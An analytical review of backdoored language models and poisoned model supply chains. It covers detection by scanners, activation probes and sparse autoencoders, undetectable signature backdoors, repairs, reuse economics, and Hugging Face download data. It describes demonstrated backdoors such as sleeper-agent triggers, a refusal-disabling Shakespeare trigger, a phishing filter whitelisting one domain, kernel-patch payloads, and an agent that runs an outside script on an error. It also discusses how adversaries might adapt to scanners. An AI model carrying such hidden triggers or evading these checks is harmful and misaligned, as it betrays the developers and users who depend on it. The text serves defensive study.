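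Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so recovering part of the phrase can be enough. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Souly and colleagues tested phrases resembling their trigger and found that their poisoned model behaved normally on them, so a developer cannot count on an inexact trigger to reveal a backdoor.

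Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could adapt to the scanner by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger, but they did not test this. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context or vary in wording. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and adds that it cannot examine models available only through an online service. That restriction hardly matters for model reuse, since the developer has the files. Adaptation is a much more serious problem, because a malicious publisher controls the training and can run the scanner too.

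### Watching the model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for probes used to detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. In other words, a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The false-alarm rate still depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

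The probes performed this well even when trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. A developer could therefore train a probe without knowing the trigger, which removes one serious obstacle. However, researchers had built these models for study, and an adversary could try to train a model whose activations look normal to a probe.

Like STRIP, a probe is mainly useful once the system is running. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that some parts of a backdoored BERT model concentrate heavily on the trigger but behave normally on clean text, so a developer who examines the model's activity on ordinary prompts would find nothing unusual. In an agent, a probe could stop the reply before it becomes an action, if the developer has access to the activations.

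Two studies of models that switch language when they encounter a trigger differ somewhat on how visible a backdoor is inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger activated largely the same components that the model uses to represent the output language, so a detector that looks for unusual components might find none.

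Both can be right, because the researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them. That is easier than noticing a trigger's effect among everything else the model does. A backdoor that switches languages can also reuse abilities the model already has, which may be less true of one that produces a fixed string of nonsense.

Triggers defined by their meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify from a model's internals which situation, such as the year being 2028, would set off a backdoor. They already knew the malicious action, which a developer usually would not know. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

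A detector can be useful even if it finds only the trigger's general topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* that disabled the model's refusals, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A reviewer would have a topic to investigate, but might dismiss it after a few harmless replies.

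### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Some backdoors cannot practically be detected by running the model. To trigger the signature-based backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature. With a signature scheme of ordinary strength, that takes around 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) operations, far more than all the world's computers could perform.

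This argument assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures efficiently. Mathematicians have not proved this for any scheme, but secure websites and software updates depend on the same assumption, so anyone who rejects it to dismiss the backdoor must also accept that much of computer security is unsound.

The argument leaves a developer several options. It does not cover a tester who reads the parameters, and a separate proof is needed to show that such a tester could not detect the backdoor. It concerns a backdoor built for this purpose, so it does not imply that backdoors made by ordinary poisoning are undetectable, and the scanner results show that many can be detected. It also does not show that the signature check would survive fine-tuning.

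A developer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. A signature is valid only for one exact message, so adding slight random noise to every input would usually invalidate the signature, unless the adversary had encoded it to tolerate noise. The noise would do little against a sticker and might reduce the system's accuracy. According to Reese and colleagues, later work by Goldwasser and colleagues provides evidence that such repairs could be practical and avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. In its final year, the programme added contests on repairing models.

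For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. This method trains a model to behave well despite deliberate disturbances to its activations. Huang and colleagues planted and then unlearned a second backdoor, a repair that also doesn't require the original trigger.

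It is difficult to confirm that a repair has removed a backdoor. If the developer's tests could not detect the backdoor before the repair, a clean result afterwards is no evidence that it is gone. The developer then has to rely on a mathematical guarantee or on how well the repair worked on other models, whose backdoors the researchers knew. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, and they warn that weaknesses may remain after a repair.

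### What file scanners can see

The malware scanners on model hubs cannot detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because such a backdoor contains no code to find. Microsoft recommends malware scanning to guard against tampering with a model's code, but a clean scan is no evidence that the model will behave as intended.

Hubs could also run behavioural scanners. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues needs hundreds of generated texts and many test prompts for each model, which is much more work than reading a file. A hub might reserve it for popular models, as Microsoft does when it offers malware scanning for high-visibility models on its own platform. The hub would miss obscure uploads, but those would put fewer people at risk.

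Altered chat templates also get past the malware scanners, because they use only ordinary template commands to add text. The attack by Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates that may be hundreds of lines long. A filter on the user's messages would not help, because the hidden instruction never passes through it.

This gap looks much easier to close than the gap for weights. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories of GGUF models, so a hub could review them all and flag any new one that differs from the original developer's version. A difference may have a legitimate reason, but a reviewer can read ten changed lines and judge what they do.

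## Is the threat realistic? Training costs, reuse, motive and the record

A backdoor that no developer can find does no harm if nobody publishes the poisoned model. Pang and colleagues call their threat model realistic, but they defend this in one paragraph without any figures. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Training a capable network has become too expensive for most developers.
2. Developers therefore reuse models that other people have trained.
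3. Untrusted third parties supply most of the models on offer.
4. Adversaries have a strong incentive to poison models, because people now use deep learning where security matters.
5. So developers should expect such attacks.

"Realistic" could mean that an attack is possible or that it is likely. High training costs, common reuse and unknown publishers would make it possible. Whether it is likely depends on what adversaries want and how else they could get it, and this part of the argument has the least evidence.

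### What it costs to train a model

Two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the computation needed to train a language model: its number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens in its training text, $D$. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. The total is

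$$C\approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned, on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of this work, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the training run takes 500,000 GPU-hours and costs $1 million. A model with 70 billion parameters would cost almost $9 million. These figures cover a single successful run and exclude salaries, data collection and failed attempts.

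The same formula applies to fine-tuning, which uses far less text. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each contain 5 million tokens. One pass through them with the 8-billion-parameter model takes about ten minutes on one GPU and costs 33 cents. A developer also pays for loading the model, testing it and repeating the run when something goes wrong, but measured costs are still low. Shao and colleagues needed about 0.7 GPU-hours on average to align a model. In the worked example, training from scratch takes three million times as much computation as fine-tuning because it uses three million times as much text.

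So the first premise holds for large language models, because few companies can spend millions of dollars on training a model that may turn out worse than a free one, while almost anyone can afford to fine-tune a free model.

It doesn't hold for many of the models that people actually download. Hugging Face (2026) gives the median size of a downloaded model in 2025 as 406 million parameters. In a separate analysis on Hugging Face's blog, models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 92% of downloads. Under the assumptions above, training a model of the median size on a trillion tokens would cost about $3,400. A small company could afford that, so if it downloads a model instead, the reason is probably convenience, or a shortage of data or skilled staff. The clinic in the skin-lesion example was short of photographs, and more computing power would not have solved that problem.

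The argument still holds after this correction, because reuse can be sensible even when it isn't necessary. But a worried developer who needs only a small model can train one, and has to trust a publisher only when the model needed is large.

Training also gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Hugging Face describes a growing number of open models, at all levels of performance, that cost 10 to 1,000 times less than the largest developers' flagship models. If the cost of a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in a little over four years. That rate is an assumption, but any steady fall would eventually make a given ability affordable.

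Most developers, however, don't want a fixed level of ability. The free models will also be better in four years, and a developer who trains their own will be competing with people who downloaded one of those. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, though the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Hugging Face attributes much of the rise in the mean to compression and to designs that use only part of the network for each token, so computation grew less than size did. Falling costs therefore help a clinic that will always want the same three labels for skin lesions much more than a company whose customers expect its assistant to match the best open models.

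### How common reuse is

Ji and colleagues tried to count reuse in public code. They collected GitHub repositories with at least ten commits in 2016 and searched their description files for machine-learning terms, which left 16,167 repositories. Of these, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular image networks, including 931 that used VGG.

Ji and colleagues looked for only five networks, so the true share of projects that reused some model was probably higher. But they do not explain how they separated projects that loaded a network's published parameters from projects that copied its design and trained it from scratch. Projects that trained their own copy would have been safe from a poisoned model.

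The practice has become much more common since. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, and both numbers had nearly doubled within a year. Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts there, though an account doesn't prove that a company runs downloaded models in its products. Derived models are better evidence of reuse, because each one is built on somebody else's parameters. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derived models, or over 200,000 counting every model with Qwen in its tags.

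In *Trustworthiness Re-use of Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Jiang, Schorlemmer and Davis (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners who reuse models from Hugging Face. They conclude that people need to know a model's provenance, among other things, and that publishers commonly omit it. Twelve interviews can't show how widespread a practice is, but they are consistent with the evidence from code, in which Nguyen and colleagues found no checks of a model's origin.

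None of these figures measures the share of AI systems that contain a downloaded model. Many developers neither train nor download a model but rent access to one that runs on its owner's computers, sending it text and receiving replies. Someone who uploads a poisoned model to a hub has no direct way into such a system, but the customer has to trust the model's owner completely. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on a security blog, objects that the owner can replace a rented model at any time without telling anyone, while a developer who has downloaded a file can keep using that exact file.

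### Who publishes the models people use

Anyone can open an account on a model hub, so most of the models there probably come from people a developer has never heard of. This matters only if developers choose those models.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads. The typical upload has very few users, so a poisoned model from a new account would most likely have few as well.

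Other counts also show that a few models and publishers receive most of the downloads. The 50 most downloaded publishers account for 80% of the total, according to the Hugging Face blog analysis. Among the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026, the top ten had 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top hundred had 53.4%, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The widely repeated claim that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, which appears in Hugging Face's 2026 report, is wrong. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues, that share belongs to 2,875 models, which they collected by taking the top 200 of every week.

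The records don't show that people mostly download models from Google, Meta and a few other famous companies, so they don't refute the premise about untrusted parties.

| Publisher | Share of downloads, June 2020 to 2025 | Share for models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Organisations in the United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
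| Organisations in China | 6.3% | 17.1% |

Models published by unaffiliated users and online groups accounted for half of all downloads over the whole period, and almost 58% for the newer models. One unaffiliated account, Bingsu, received 5.3% of downloads since 2020, more than Facebook's 4.6%. The leading publisher among the newer models was lmstudio-community, which publishes ready-to-run copies of models that other developers made. It received 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of such intermediaries, who compress, fine-tune or repackage a company's model before most users get it.

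An unaffiliated volunteer with years of good uploads may deserve more trust than an unknown company. But someone who downloads a volunteer's compressed copy of a model usually can't tell whether the volunteer changed anything else, because compression itself changes the file's hash. An adversary who took over a popular intermediary's account could reach all its users, and a volunteer may well guard an account less carefully than Google does.

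The table counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. Longpre and colleagues chose this limit because automatic programs keep fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For instance, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model from Meta every time they test their code. Without the limit, older and better-known models make up a larger share of downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of a later Hugging Face study, reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

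The limited count is the better guide for an adversary who wants developers to pick a new poisoned model, because it comes closer to counting people's choices. The automatic downloads matter for poisoned updates, because a program that always fetches the latest version of an existing model would also fetch a poisoned one. However, the poisoned version wouldn't harm a test program that ignores the model's answers.

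The premise has become truer since Pang and colleagues wrote it. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI made up 40% to 60% of Hugging Face downloads, and models from the top 100 developers made up over 90%. So in 2020 untrusted parties did not supply most of the models people used, though they may have supplied most of those on offer. These records cover only one hub, and Pang and colleagues may have had other collections in mind.

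Models from well-known publishers are not entirely safe either, because attackers can plant documents in their training data, an attack that Souly and colleagues studied. Anthropic, which took part in that research, stresses that larger models were no harder to poison this way.

### What the attack costs the adversary

The adversary can download the same free model as everybody else, alter it and publish the altered copy. The cost of training a model from scratch, which pushes developers towards reuse, therefore doesn't hold the adversary back.

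Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures on cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 that a model can be poisoned in about an hour for less than $100. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her post in French translation. She first ran a harmless test, fine-tuning a model to write JavaScript names with underscores between words, and it did so even when she told it to use the other common style. Then she built a real backdoor. Digital Trends reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

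Digital Trends does not name the model, give a success rate or mention a trigger. The trigger is the most important omission, because a model that always writes flawed code is easier to make than one that does so only when triggered. It is also easier to catch, since a developer who runs a security checker on its code will soon notice something wrong.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor with a definite trigger, in a model fine-tuned to behave as if its instructions contained a hidden line about one web domain. The fine-tuning reportedly took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one GPU. As a coding assistant, the model added a malicious script to web pages. As a phishing filter, it confidently classified every email from the chosen domain as safe. The second use would clearly appeal to criminals, who choose the address they send from and so can supply the trigger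 for free.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a trigger that depends on the user's task. A researcher trained backdoors into five open models of different designs, using one small adapter for each. When the user asked for a change to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers, every output contained the added payload. The models behaved normally on all the other tasks the researcher tried. Kernel developers review changes before accepting them, so the payload would still have to get past a person who knows the code. A company that uses its own modified kernel may review changes less carefully.

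An attacker may not need to retrain the model. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, backdoored a model with 8 billion parameters by altering ten neurons that it rarely uses. He then set the model to work as an agent repairing a web server. The agent did its job for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, it issued a command to download and run an outside script. Papailiopoulos says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked out much of the technique after he asked it whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it. If so, the attack may soon require little expertise as well as little money.

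Paxton-Fear used ten examples, while Pallakonda and colleagues never obtained a backdoor with fewer than 750. They wanted a model that uploaded passwords in one year and behaved correctly in every other, and such a precise trigger needs many pairs of examples to teach the difference. Harmful behavior that is always present needs far fewer. Even 750 examples isn't much of an obstacle, since Pallakonda and colleagues generated many times that number for their own training set.

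Computing is probably the smallest part of a careful adversary's work. More effort goes into steps that the demonstrations leave out: making the model attractive, building up an account that people trust, finding a trigger that will reach the right system, and checking that the backdoor survives whatever the developer does next.

### Why an attacker might choose something simpler

Pang and colleagues infer that adversaries have an incentive to attack because important systems use deep learning. Ji and colleagues list some possible rewards, such as getting a phishing page past a web filter or passing a face check as somebody else. These examples show that a successful attack could be worth a lot, but an adversary would have little reason to poison a model if an easier attack gave the same result.

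In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, make the sceptical case. They argue that academic attacks on AI often ignore the conditions in which real systems run and may fail under them. An attacker who already has access to a victim's computers will often find an ordinary cyber attack on the AI system more practical than one that requires gradient calculations.

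This is a strong objection to the crafted inputs in Pang and colleagues' joint attack. Someone who can intercept a hospital's photographs and alter them pixel by pixel has already broken into the hospital's computers, and could probably change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead. It is a much weaker objection to the poisoned model, because the developer brings the model into the organisation, so an adversary can use it without ever entering the organisation's network. Smith and Ingram themselves count poisoned public models among the supply-chain risks, and they expect intruders to become more interested in manipulating what AI systems output.

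A poisoned model is a less effective attack than an ordinary malicious download. Suppose an adversary spends $100 on a model and 2,000 people download it. Most of them will try it once and forget it, change it in a way that breaks the backdoor, or build something the trigger never reaches. If one download in a thousand ends in a successful attack, the adversary has two victims and needs to make only $50 from each to recover the cost. But if the adversary had hidden a malicious program in the download and one person in ten had run it, there would be 200 victims, all on the first day. The rates are invented, but the gap has a real cause. Malicious code only has to run once, whereas a poisoned network has to be adopted, survive adaptation and then receive an input containing its trigger.

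Criminals seem to have made the same comparison. The known attackers on Hugging Face used programs or altered templates to mine cryptocurrency, steal passwords or take control of computers. Some attackers used no model at all. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. The attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software index under the name of a component that PyTorch needed. The standard installation tool gave that index priority, so it installed the fake package, which collected user names, system settings and personal files.

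If hubs and developers get better at blocking malicious code, which is currently the easier attack, poisoned weights will become relatively more attractive to attackers. The safetensors format already blocks one route for malicious code, but it doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights.

Some adversaries would also prefer the poisoned model today, because the harm it does can pass for an ordinary mistake. A stolen password or a mining program leaves traces that an investigator can recognise, but a false "epidermal" label looks like an error that a clean classifier would make. A poisoned model therefore suits someone who wants to cause one harmful decision without anyone suspecting a crime. It also suits someone who wants flawed code in a particular company's product, since programmers often write flawed code by accident. Such an adversary needs patience and a specific target, which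 suggests an intelligence service or a determined insider more than a criminal gang looking for quick money.

A large publisher could also poison its own model, by choice or on a government's orders. It would not need to attract users, because people already use its models. But it also has the most to lose. If somebody found a deliberate backdoor in Qwen, all of its derivatives and every later release from Alibaba would come under suspicion. A government in a serious conflict might care less about the company's reputation than the company does.

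### Whether anyone has done it

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classes malicious pre-trained models as a supply-chain attack. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has entries for AI supply-chain compromise. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* lists training, fine-tuning and model conversion as points at which an attacker can add a backdoor. Defenders can use these entries to plan, but an entry does not show that the attack has occurred outside research, because researchers' demonstrations are enough to justify one.

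This record contains no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or a state planting a backdoor in a published model's weights. Semgrep acknowledged in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep sells security tools and was arguing for independent audits of AI models, so it had good reason to mention a case if it knew of one. Its statement does not cover obscure models, where a trial run or an attack on a single victim would be more likely.

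Two reported counts of "malicious models" are of models containing malicious code, though they could be mistaken for evidence of poisoned networks. Trend Micro cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Smith and Ingram mention over 100 malicious models, discovered in early 2024, that exploited the pickle format. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an overview in a computer-science magazine, includes backdoored networks among its types of malicious model, but it illustrates them with researchers' experiments and is mostly about embedded programs. The altered templates that the Malspark scan found in November 2026 also left the networks unchanged.

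The security database that Nguyen and colleagues used has a "backdoor" category, drawn from a scanning project that had made 4 million scans by April 2025. The name can mislead. The category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, the sequence of calculations it performs. Scanners can detect those changes, but they can't recognise a backdoor that consists of ordinary-looking parameters in an ordinary architecture. A flag in the database also doesn't prove that anybody meant harm.

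The absence of public cases should give a developer little comfort. Suppose each poisoned model on the hub had a 1% chance of having its backdoor discovered and publicly reported. With 100 such models in circulation, there would be a 37% chance of no public case. The 1% figure may be too high, since Microsoft describes the research behind its backdoor scanner as groundwork for a practical tool.

The lack of reported attacks is evidence against large-scale ones. If backdoored agents had uploaded the passwords of thousands of users, some of those users would have noticed the stolen accounts, and an investigator could have found the uploads in the network records, whatever had caused them. People caught the malicious programs on Hugging Face within days or months because the programs did visible things to many computers. A poisoned model that attacked on the same scale would probably have been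 discovered by now, though one that misclassified a single photograph probably would not.

Whether a case exists also depends on what counts as poisoning. Semgrep points out that open models already refuse certain requests by design, and that some users may call this poisoning while others call it alignment. A model that gives the official answer on one political subject and behaves normally on all others fits the equation for a poisoned model fairly well, with questions on that subject as the target set. Few people would call it an attack if the publisher disclosed that the model avoids the subject. The disagreement is harder to settle if the publisher hides it, and no one can tell from the parameters what the publisher intended.

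The sceptical post on flyingpenguin argues that open models are nevertheless the easiest to investigate, because anybody can examine the weights, while outsiders can't audit a closed model at all. The post also points out that a malicious copy can't affect developers who stay with the original release, but this doesn't help them if the maker poisoned the original.

The post's most ambitious suggestion is to repeat the training from documented data and compare the result with the published model. For most models, nobody outside the publisher could do this. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Even where the data is available, repeating the training would cost as much as the original run, and for a large model that expense is why the developer chose to download it.
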